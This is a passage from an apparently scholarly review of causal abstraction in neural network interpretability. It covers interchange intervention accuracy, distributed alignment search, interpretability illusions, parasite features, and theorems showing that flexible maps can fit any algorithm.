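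The worst-case error gives a guarantee, but a very unlikely intervention can determine it. One could set a room to an average of 70°F (21°C) by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model based on temperature would predict the effects badly, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights the error from each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. If the heater has a fan, nearly all the weight goes to arrangements in which the heat is spread fairly evenly. Their definition still takes the highest average error across high-level interventions, such as thermostat settings. Geiger and colleagues let the modeller average over these interventions as well. One can also calculate the probability of an error above some threshold, which suits people who can tolerate small errors but not large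 ones.

Averaging makes the result depend, like EI, on how often one performs each intervention. In the same-or-different network, suppose an experimenter sets H₁ and H₂ to all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often, with the map still classifying (1, 1) as "same". The circuit then predicts the answer correctly three times in four. The same circuit is correct every time on the same network if the experimenter uses only the combinations that inputs produce.

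The right choice depends on what the model is for. An average is reasonable for a general description of how a system works, but less suitable when a rare failure would be serious, because a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong in those rare cases. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input but not others.

Beckers and colleagues also point out that errors can grow when a detailed model is translated into a high-level one. Suppose a detailed model of a room gives a temperature of 19.01°C when the true temperature is 18.99°C. If the map to the high-level model divides temperatures into "cold" and "warm" at 19°C, this 0.02°C error produces the wrong high-level state.

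### What a match establishes about the system

A match shows more than that the network gives correct answers. Consider another circuit for the same-or-different task, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result. It gives the same answers as the first circuit on all 16 inputs, because both output "alike" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But it isn't a constructive abstraction of the network. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set every hidden unit to 0, although A₁ equals A₃ only in the first, so no group of hidden units can encode whether A₁ equals A₃. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish the two circuits, but causal abstraction shows that only the first describes how the network gets its answer.

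Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that when a transformation is exact, we can treat the high-level variables as "causal entities" in their own right, not just as functions of the real causes at the lower level. This conclusion follows if a cause only has to make a difference to its effect, but not if it must also produce the effect in Kim's sense.

The conclusion also holds only for a particular map and a particular set of interventions. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups, and the members of each group respond to campaign advertisements in the same way. A model of the group totals correctly predicts the effects of showing or withdrawing an advertisement. It has no intervention that corresponds to persuading a single voter, so it matches the voter-level model only if such interventions are excluded. The choice of map matters just as much, because the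 test can become almost impossible to fail if any map is allowed.

Causal abstraction compares a high-level model with a low-level model of the system, rather than with the system itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that any claim about what a physical object such as a brain computes has to start from a causal model of that object. If the low-level model of a brain is wrong, a perfect match with it proves little about the brain. This problem largely doesn't arise for artificial neural networks, because researchers know the low-level model exactly.

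Many levels can pass the test at once. Every model is an exact transformation of itself, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is also an exact transformation of the original model. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The most detailed model includes every comparison and swap. A coarser one includes only the list after each pass, and the coarsest goes straight from the unsorted list to the sorted one. All three are correct about the interventions they cover.

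The definitions do not rank these levels. Rubenstein and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model" and offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Someone who wants to know how bubble sort works will prefer the model with the swaps, while someone who only needs a sorted list will prefer the coarsest model. Causal abstraction can show that both models are true of the same program, but it takes a further argument to show that one of them is the program's real level.

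## Interchange interventions and what they show about trained networks

The same-or-different network is small enough to check by hand, but a language model has thousands of activations in every layer, and nobody designed it to follow a particular algorithm. Researchers therefore test a sample of interventions and count how many of the results a proposed algorithm predicts. They mostly use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another, so every copied value is one the network produces on some input.

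### The procedure

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z.

1. Choose an algorithm that could explain the network's answers, and a variable in it to test. Here the algorithm calculates S = x + y and then S + z, and the variable is S.
2. Choose the activations that might hold this variable.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. On the base (1, 2, 3), the network normally answers 6.
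4. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if S took its value from the source. With the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9, so the answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Run the network on the source and record the chosen activations. Then run it on the base and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
6. Check whether the network now answers 12.
7. Repeat with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

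A wrong answer can also be informative. The network would still answer 6 if the chosen activations had no effect, 9 if they held only x, and 15 if they held all three digits.

Interchange interventions only use values that some input produces, and IIA compares only the final answers, while the consistency equation covers every high-level variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it says that a perfect IIA for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models.

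Low scores should also be interpreted carefully. In a task with two equally common answers, the algorithm may predict that half of all swaps leave the answer unchanged, so activations that have no effect on the output would still have an IIA of 0.5.

### A test on pairs of sentences

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied networks that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm they proposed compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. BERT, a language model they trained further on this task, classified 88.5% of the test examples correctly. A BiLSTM, an older type of network they trained from scratch, got 46.3% right.

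They tested one phrase-level variable at a time, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences. For each candidate location in the network, they took 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly and tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They didn't expect the algorithm to fit the network on every example, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every variable, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the BiLSTM.

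A group counted only if it included at least one swap that should change the answer, because otherwise activations with no effect could pass. Requiring only one is a weak safeguard, since most of a group's successes could still be swaps that shouldn't change the answer.

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover a variable from a network's activations. The probes recovered the relation between the objects at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Recovering a variable from activations is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it in the way the algorithm proposes.

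Researchers can also train a network to match an algorithm, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) did with BERT on the same task. Task accuracy and IIA were both nearly perfect when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later. This shows that BERT can implement the algorithm, but not that ordinary training leads it to do so.

### Variables spread over many neurons

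Early studies looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units:

- H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂
- H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. The algorithm stores X₁ in one variable and X₂ in another, then checks whether both are 1.

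Suppose we match H₁ with the first variable. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the algorithm predicts "true". Swapping H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This is the only failure among all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so IIA is 0.94 even though H₁ mixes the two inputs. An activation with no effect would have an IIA of 0.75 here, so 0.94 is less impressive than it looks.

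The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate equals X₁ and the second equals X₂. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again before the network continues. In the example, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. Every other swap also succeeds, so IIA is 1.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a whole layer. Researchers choose how many rotated coordinates should hold each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The learned rotation is an alignment map in which one neuron can contribute to several variables.

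Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a larger version of the same-or-different task, in which each of the four objects is a list of random numbers. They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then compared three algorithms that also solve it. These are the best IIA scores for the first layer:

| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Best groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 | 0.73 |
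| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network therefore compares the members of each pair, but no separate groups of neurons hold the results. A search limited to neurons would have wrongly rejected the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for "first pair same" merely stored the objects, leaving later layers to compare them. They tried to find the first object within those coordinates and got an IIA of only 0.51, which is close to chance. The result was different for BERT on a task that depends on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The coordinates for this relation had an IIA of 1.00, but they could be split into one part for each word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so they stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

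These are the best scores from three attempts, measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation. DAS can also raise IIA in an untrained network if its layers are large enough, so a high score does not always show what a network learned in training.

### Larger language models

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lies between two limits. An algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit, matched the model well, and the match held when the researchers changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. Another algorithm, which compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range, gives the same answers but matched the model less closely.

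Standard DAS would have required a separate search for each possible number of coordinates. Wu and colleagues used a version called Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and learns both the rotation and which coordinates to swap.

Researchers must still decide which layers and words to search. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow the options by recording how swaps at each location change the network's output, then matching these changes to those caused by swapping each variable in the algorithm. Guiding DAS this way made it about 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, and 3.6 times faster on binary addition with a smaller network. Accuracy was similar to that of a full search. They also measure IIA on inputs not used in the search, which is a stricter test than in the 2023 experiments.

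### What a single score leaves out

An IIA of 0.8 could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or completely right on most inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

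They first trained the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple comparisons. One location had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.78 for the final answer. Treating the location as holding the final answer worked well on inputs where "P and Q" was false, but the answer on those inputs is just R, so the location actually held R. Repeating the analysis for "P and Q" showed that the model combined P and Q before using R. The formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)" always gives the same answer, but it doesn't describe how the model computes it.

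Another experiment tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B finds an answer by its position in a list. The prompts list ten people filling containers with drinks and end with a question about who filled a particular one. Only 24% of prompt pairs were linked. The hypothesis held when the question was about one of the first three people or the last, and failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used only the position picked out new prompts on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%.

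The method needs a safeguard against swaps that should not change the output. When Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city, IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities and for swaps between two Spanish-speaking ones. These swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so activations with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the activations they tested do not represent language in general.

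IIA also depends on which swaps the experimenter chooses. In the network that checks for two 1s, matching H₁ with X₁ gives an IIA of 0.94 over all pairs of inputs, but only 0.75 if X₂ is always 1. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state the distribution of inputs and interventions and report a margin of error. For a margin of ε and an error probability of δ, the basic formula for the number of swaps is:

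n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. The formula applies only if researchers fix the number of swaps in advance. Asiaee provides wider margins for researchers who check results as they go and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. These margins account for sampling error but not for a poor choice of distribution.

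### The subspace illusion

A swap can also give the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur in a network with three hidden units that copies its input, X, to its output, Y:

- H₁ = X, H₂ = 0, H₃ = X
- Y = 2H₂ + H₃

All the information travels through H₃. H₁ carries the input but has no effect on the output, while H₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base is X = 0 and the source is X = 1. A successful swap then changes Y from 0 to 1.

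| What we swap | H₁, H₂, H₃ after the swap | Y |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| H₂ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| H₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction that mixes H₁ and H₂ equally | ½, ½, 0 | 1 |

Swapping along H₁ or H₂ alone does not work, but swapping along their mixture gives an IIA of 1. The source differs from the base along the mixture because of H₁, and the swap turns half of that difference into activity in H₂, which then changes the output. H₃ also has an IIA of 1, so the DAS objective does not favor it over the mixture.

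Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in language models, including in a factual recall task. They don't reject swaps along learned directions, but they ask for further evidence that the network normally uses those directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and acceptable. They also attribute the illusions in language models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

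The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it doesn't remove the problem in the three-unit network. The mixed direction is enough for controlling the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network copies its input, and IIA alone would not reveal the mistake.

### States that no input produces

In the illusion, the swap sets H₂ to ½, although H₂ is 0 on every input. Copying activations from real runs therefore doesn't guarantee a state that some input would produce, because the copied part and the part left in place may never occur together. This can also happen in the same-or-different network, where swapping only the first hidden unit can leave the first two units both at 1, which no input does.

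*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often produce "divergent representations", which are activations pushed away from their natural range. Some are harmless because they differ from natural activations only in ways that don't affect behaviour, but others are pernicious because they activate normally dormant pathways.

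The three-unit network has both kinds of unnatural state. Swapping H₃ alone makes it differ from H₁, which never happens naturally, but the output doesn't depend on H₁, so the swap still correctly identifies the pathway in use. Swapping along the mixed direction activates the dormant H₂ and gives a misleading result. Banning every unnatural state would therefore rule out some valid evidence too.

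Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps activations close to their natural range after a swap. In the same-or-different network, swapping both units for a pair together is enough. The penalty makes pernicious cases less likely, but a state close to the natural range can still activate a dormant pathway.

### A benchmark with known answers

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct algorithm, so it is hard to tell when IIA is wrong. For *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore built ten systems with known high-level explanations. Nine were simulations of a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one dimension, heat flow in two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 processor. The tenth was a small transformer, the type of network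 used in language models, whose weights they compiled from a program that ranks numbers.

For each system, they also created incorrect versions by changing the explanation, the system or the map between them. They then tested more than 30 metrics, which compare outputs, responses to changed inputs, the information that each level carries, or the effects of interventions. Only those that compare the effects of interventions reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones.

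Méloux and colleagues also introduced a metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE). Like the average error in approximate causal abstraction, it compares the two routes in the consistency equation and averages the difference over many interventions. Its interventions can set variables to values that no input produces, and can change several variables at once. CAE also overwrites low-level variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and counts any resulting change in the high-level result as an error.

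Six further experiments each contained one specific mistake that is hard or impossible to see in ordinary behaviour:

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the irrelevance test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| It omits two variables that provide a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
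| It gives an intermediate value as 3x when it is 2x, then corrects for this later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| It has x affect y through m, when x affects y directly | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| It is wrong only about an intermediate state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| It has x affect y directly, when x affects y through m | Missed | Detected | Detected |

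The backup path shows why the irrelevance test matters. The output is on if m is on or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is on. Normally a and b don't differ, so m seems to determine the output by itself. Swapping m can't reveal the backup path, but changing a or b can.

The third mistake is less serious. The system calculates m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation calculates m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Swapping in m from another run gives the same output in both, so IIA doesn't detect the mistake. Setting m to 6 exposes it, because the system then outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. But the explanation would be correct if the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5. The explanation mislabels the intermediate value but is right about what depends on what.

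Two of the results for IIA are surprising. IIA detected a mistake about a state that no input produces, although swaps only copy values that occur in real runs and so shouldn't reveal it. Random noise in the variables may explain this. IIA also missed the mistake in the last experiment, although swapping m should change y in the system but not in the explanation. The score of two out of six therefore partly reflects how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA, and another version might miss different mistakes.

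CAE's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same researchers designed the metric and the experiments. In at least eight of the ten main systems, the explanation treats no variables as irrelevant, so the extra test had nothing to change. CAE's advantage comes mainly from the first two mistakes in the table. Even so, the benchmark suggests that researchers should also disturb the activations an algorithm leaves out before claiming that it fully explains a behaviour.

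CAE also worked well as a measure of how closely an explanation fits a system. For a thin gas, the ideal gas law's prediction of pressure had an error of 0.02. The error rose as the gas became denser and its particles interacted more, and it approached 1 when the law no longer applied. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an incorrect explanation. The number needed to find a rare mistake grows in proportion to its rarity.

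The causal information bottleneck is the closest metric to effective information (EI) that Méloux and colleagues describe, though they do not describe EI itself. It weighs how much a description compresses a system against how much can be learned about the output by intervening on it. It often gave high errors to correct explanations. This is weak evidence about EI, because EI measures the causal strength of one level and was never meant to check whether an explanation of another level is correct.

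The benchmark contains no trained network, and CAE would be harder to apply to one because researchers would need to know which activations correspond to each value of a variable, including values that no input produces. In the same-or-different network, some of those activations have no correct label. Méloux and colleagues count an error about an unreachable state as a failure, while Grant and colleagues want interventions to stay well inside the natural range of activations. Which approach is better depends on the claim. Researchers can ignore unreachable states when explaining how a network handles its usual inputs, but not when predicting what it will do after someone edits its activations.

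## Which mappings between network and algorithm should count

Researchers often use an alignment map when they test an algorithm with interchange interventions, and they choose which kinds of map to allow. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. If every invertible function is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs it. Philosophers had a similar worry about computation long before anyone tested algorithms on neural networks.

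### Rocks that compute

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that under loose standards any physical system implements any computation. Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through four physical states, one each minute. By these standards, the rock implements a program that alternates between states A and B if we label its first and third physical states A and its second and fourth B. With different labels, the same physical states implement a different program.

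David Chalmers replied that going through a sequence of states once is not enough to implement a program. A program also determines what would have happened from other states or with other inputs, and the labels on the rock don't cover those cases. As Geiger and colleagues explain, Chalmers also described program states as having several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

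Causal abstraction seems to meet both requirements. Its consistency equation covers what would happen under interventions, and constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables. But when researchers transform a trained network's activations before looking for parts, what counts as a part depends on the transformation they choose.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much work a map can do. The same-or-different algorithm calculates B₁ (first pair same) and B₂ (second pair same), then compares them. Another circuit for the task works like this:

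- D₁ = 1 if the first pair is the same, otherwise 0
- D₂ = 1 if the two pairs match, calculated directly from all four inputs, otherwise 0
- C = D₂

No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair is the same. But the second pair is the same exactly when D₁ = D₂, so an invertible map can turn D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂. Suppose the first pair is different and the second is the same. Then D₁ and D₂ are both 0, which the map translates as B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. If we set B₁ to 1, the map translates the result back into D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, and the answer changes to "alike", as it would in the algorithm. Yet the circuit only copies D₂ to get this answer, and it is the map that compares B₁ with B₂ to compute D₂.

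### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. Their theorem concerns interchange interventions and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
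4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and a spare unit in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

If all five hold, then for every algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes it a causal abstraction of the network.

The proof relies on each layer retaining all the information in the input. In the earlier example, a network adds three digits and the algorithm first calculates S = x + y. Each input produces different activations, so a map can give every coordinate of a layer a number that identifies the entire input, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3). We can then calculate x + y from just the coordinate we assign to S.

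We now swap S from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3). The coordinate for S is then 456 and the others are 123. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose some that make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. To fit an algorithm that stores only x, we would choose activations that make the network output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Small changes to them don't change the output, so there are always enough to give each combination different activations.

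The finished map is in effect a table of the algorithm's output for every possible swap. The network contributes only a record of the input and the ability to produce each output.

The assumptions are realistic for many networks, though not all. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. The hand-built same-or-different network does not satisfy it, and the network's loss of information about its inputs ruled out the rival circuit that compares A₁ with A₃. If every layer had kept that information, however faintly, some map could have made the rival fit.

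This result is narrower than Putnam's because it doesn't apply to a rock or to a network that fails the task. But Chalmers's reply to Putnam doesn't work against it, because each variable has its own coordinate and every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent, using an invertible neural network instead of the rotation used in distributed alignment search. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps not used in training.

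They began with the version of the same-or-different task in which each object is a list of random numbers. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer for the algorithm that stores whether each pair is the same. With the flexible map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop had seemed to show where in the network the comparison was easiest to find, but it depended on the choice of map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

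Sutter and colleagues then tried an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, including the two smaller ones that had not learned it. IIA was nearly perfect even for untrained models. A match is therefore possible even when the fifth assumption fails, because the map can supply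 an ability that the network lacks.

One experiment had a known right answer. Let P, Q and R each say whether the objects in one of three pairs are equal. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always agree, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then tested both formulas on both networks. These are the approximate results from the second layer on:

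| Formula the network learned to use | Rotation, correct formula | Rotation, other formula | Flexible map, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Q and (P or R) | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Rotations identified the right formula both times, and the flexible map could not tell the two apart.

Two other results make the problem look less severe. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. On the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the flexible map failed, apparently because it had depended on the particular names. On the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well.

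In the same-or-different task, an algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the flexible map never got above 55%, even on its training examples. When trained on only 1,000, it reached 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

The network retained information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But it had moved inputs that gave the same results for both comparisons closer together. Before the first layer, the closest such inputs were about twice as close together as the closest inputs with different results. In the third layer, they were about 45 times closer. The information this algorithm needs depended on differences too small for a map of limited size to use. In practice, then, even a flexible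 map can fail to fit an algorithm that relies on information the network has mostly discarded.

### Whether linear maps are enough

The usual way to avoid these results is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks store features along directions or in flat subspaces of their activations. One argument for the hypothesis is that each layer begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a linear feature from the previous layer in a single step.

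The Pythia experiments give it some support. The largest model began to learn the naming task around training step 3,000. IIA with a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while IIA with a flexible eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. IIA with a rotation was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of a task itself.

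Some networks don't fit the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though such models do have features that need several dimensions, such as a circle for the days of the week. But most searches have used linear maps, which would miss a non-linear variable. Using more flexible maps brings back the original problem, so causal abstraction can't determine by itself which mappings should count.

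Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An added unit records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so gender can't affect the verb.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gender unit is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The value along the number direction is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" when this value is above 0 and "is" otherwise. We then take the value along an equal mixture of the two directions from a sentence about a woman and put it into a sentence about a man. This swap turns the gender difference of 2 into an increase of 1 along each direction. The number value rises to 0.5, so the model writes "are" after "the man". The reverse swap gives "is", so gender seems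 to control the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It resembles the subspace illusion, except that the direction that changes the output is one the model normally uses for a different concept. They found parasite features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that behaving correctly under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

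In the gender example, a better choice of swaps would reveal the mistake. Swapping between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the verb stays "is" when the hypothesis predicts "are". This won't expose every parasite feature, but it is a reason to report results separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't.

Many researchers still prefer linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) use them in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* because non-linear ones "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies". This is a sensible default, since a match under a rotation is better evidence than a match under a map that also fits untrained networks, provided researchers also check for parasite features.

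### Simplicity, naturalness and representation

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed solutions included checking how well the probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its errors. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, none of these settled the debate.

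A complexity penalty counts heavily against the maps in the theorem, because a table with an answer for every swap takes far more bits to describe than the algorithm does. The complexity of the map needed also seems to change with training. As the largest Pythia model learned the naming task, maps with only one or two layers came to match the algorithm to the model perfectly, whereas at first the match had needed a deeper map. But researchers must still decide how to measure complexity and how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, so which maps count depends partly on their choices, much as EI depends on the choice of intervention distribution.

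Some philosophers would instead require a map to pick out natural parts. This would exclude contrived maps, but it requires an account of what makes a part natural. Single neurons are natural in an obvious sense, but allowing only single neurons would rule out the algorithm that distributed alignment search found in the same-or-different network.

A theory of representation might also narrow the choice. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". If we knew independently that certain activations represent "first pair same", we could require the map to use them. But many philosophers think an internal state gets its meaning largely from its causal role. If the map determines which parts have which roles, an overly permissive map will produce too many representations as well as too many algorithms. The theory can help only if meaning depends partly on something else, such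 as how the system learned.

Geiger and colleagues point out that appeals to naturalness or representation go beyond interventionism, because under the theorem's maps the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention.

### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore accept that a network implements every algorithm for which a fitting map exists. If someone cares only about one fixed behaviour of one network, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could provide, since the map lets us control the network perfectly through the algorithm's variables and set each variable without disturbing the others. But they don't think every such claim explains much, even if it is true. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and they often have only a rough idea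 of what the task includes.

These maps add little control, because the theorem's third assumption already implies that anyone who can overwrite a whole layer can make the network give any answer. In the example with three digits, whoever builds the map has to work out the algorithm's answer to each swap beforehand, so the map provides nothing that running the algorithm separately would not. If such a map is a perfect explanation of the behaviour by interventionist standards, that is a reason to want more from an explanation than those standards require.

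Geiger and colleagues look to generalisation for further evidence about which mappings should count. Suppose a child solves the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child solves it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If it doesn't, the child's internal state represented sameness only for a limited range of things.

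The same reasoning applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. The variables helped predict when a model would succeed on a new version of a task, for instance when a price was in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Such predictions depend on the model representing new inputs in the same way as old ones, and a table built for particular inputs can't ensure that.

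Generalisation explains the result of the experiment on names. A trained model has learned to treat different names alike, so a map that works for some names is likely to work for the rest. In the untrained model, which had not learned this, the map failed when the names changed.

However, generalisation doesn't always identify the right algorithm. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the objects were lists of random numbers, so almost all the test inputs contained objects that hadn't been used to fit the map. The flexible map still fitted both formulas. New examples of the same kind are therefore a weak test. A stronger test would change the kind of input, for example by using numbers outside the original range.

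An algorithm that fails to generalise may still correctly describe the network on the inputs it was meant to cover. For example, Gemma-2-2B used position to find only some of the people in a list, but the claim that it used position can still be true if limited to those people.

### Many algorithms for one network

Restricting the maps reduces the number of algorithms that fit but may still leave several. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and others, showed that more than one algorithm can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of a network. These results seem to cast doubt on the idea that there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses.

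Some of these cases are harmless. In the trained same-or-different network, the algorithm that stores whether each pair is the same fitted almost perfectly, and so did the one that stores this only for the first pair. The second algorithm is the first with one variable left out, so both can describe the network accurately.

Other pairs of algorithms seem to conflict, and we can compare them by asking what each predicts about the same physical intervention. In the circuit that calculates D₁ and D₂, the output copies D₂, so overwriting D₁ alone doesn't change the answer. Someone who identifies B₁ with D₁ alone would wrongly expect it to change. Someone who uses the map would say that setting B₁ means changing D₁ and, where necessary, D₂. That claim is true, but it concerns a different intervention. The two claims seemed to conflict only because neither specified what setting B₁ involves.

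Non-uniqueness therefore rules out the idea that a network has a single algorithm regardless of the map. Claims about algorithms still aren't arbitrary, because once researchers specify the kind of map, the network determines whether an algorithm fits. For example, with rotations, each of the two networks trained on different formulas fitted its own formula much better than the other formula.

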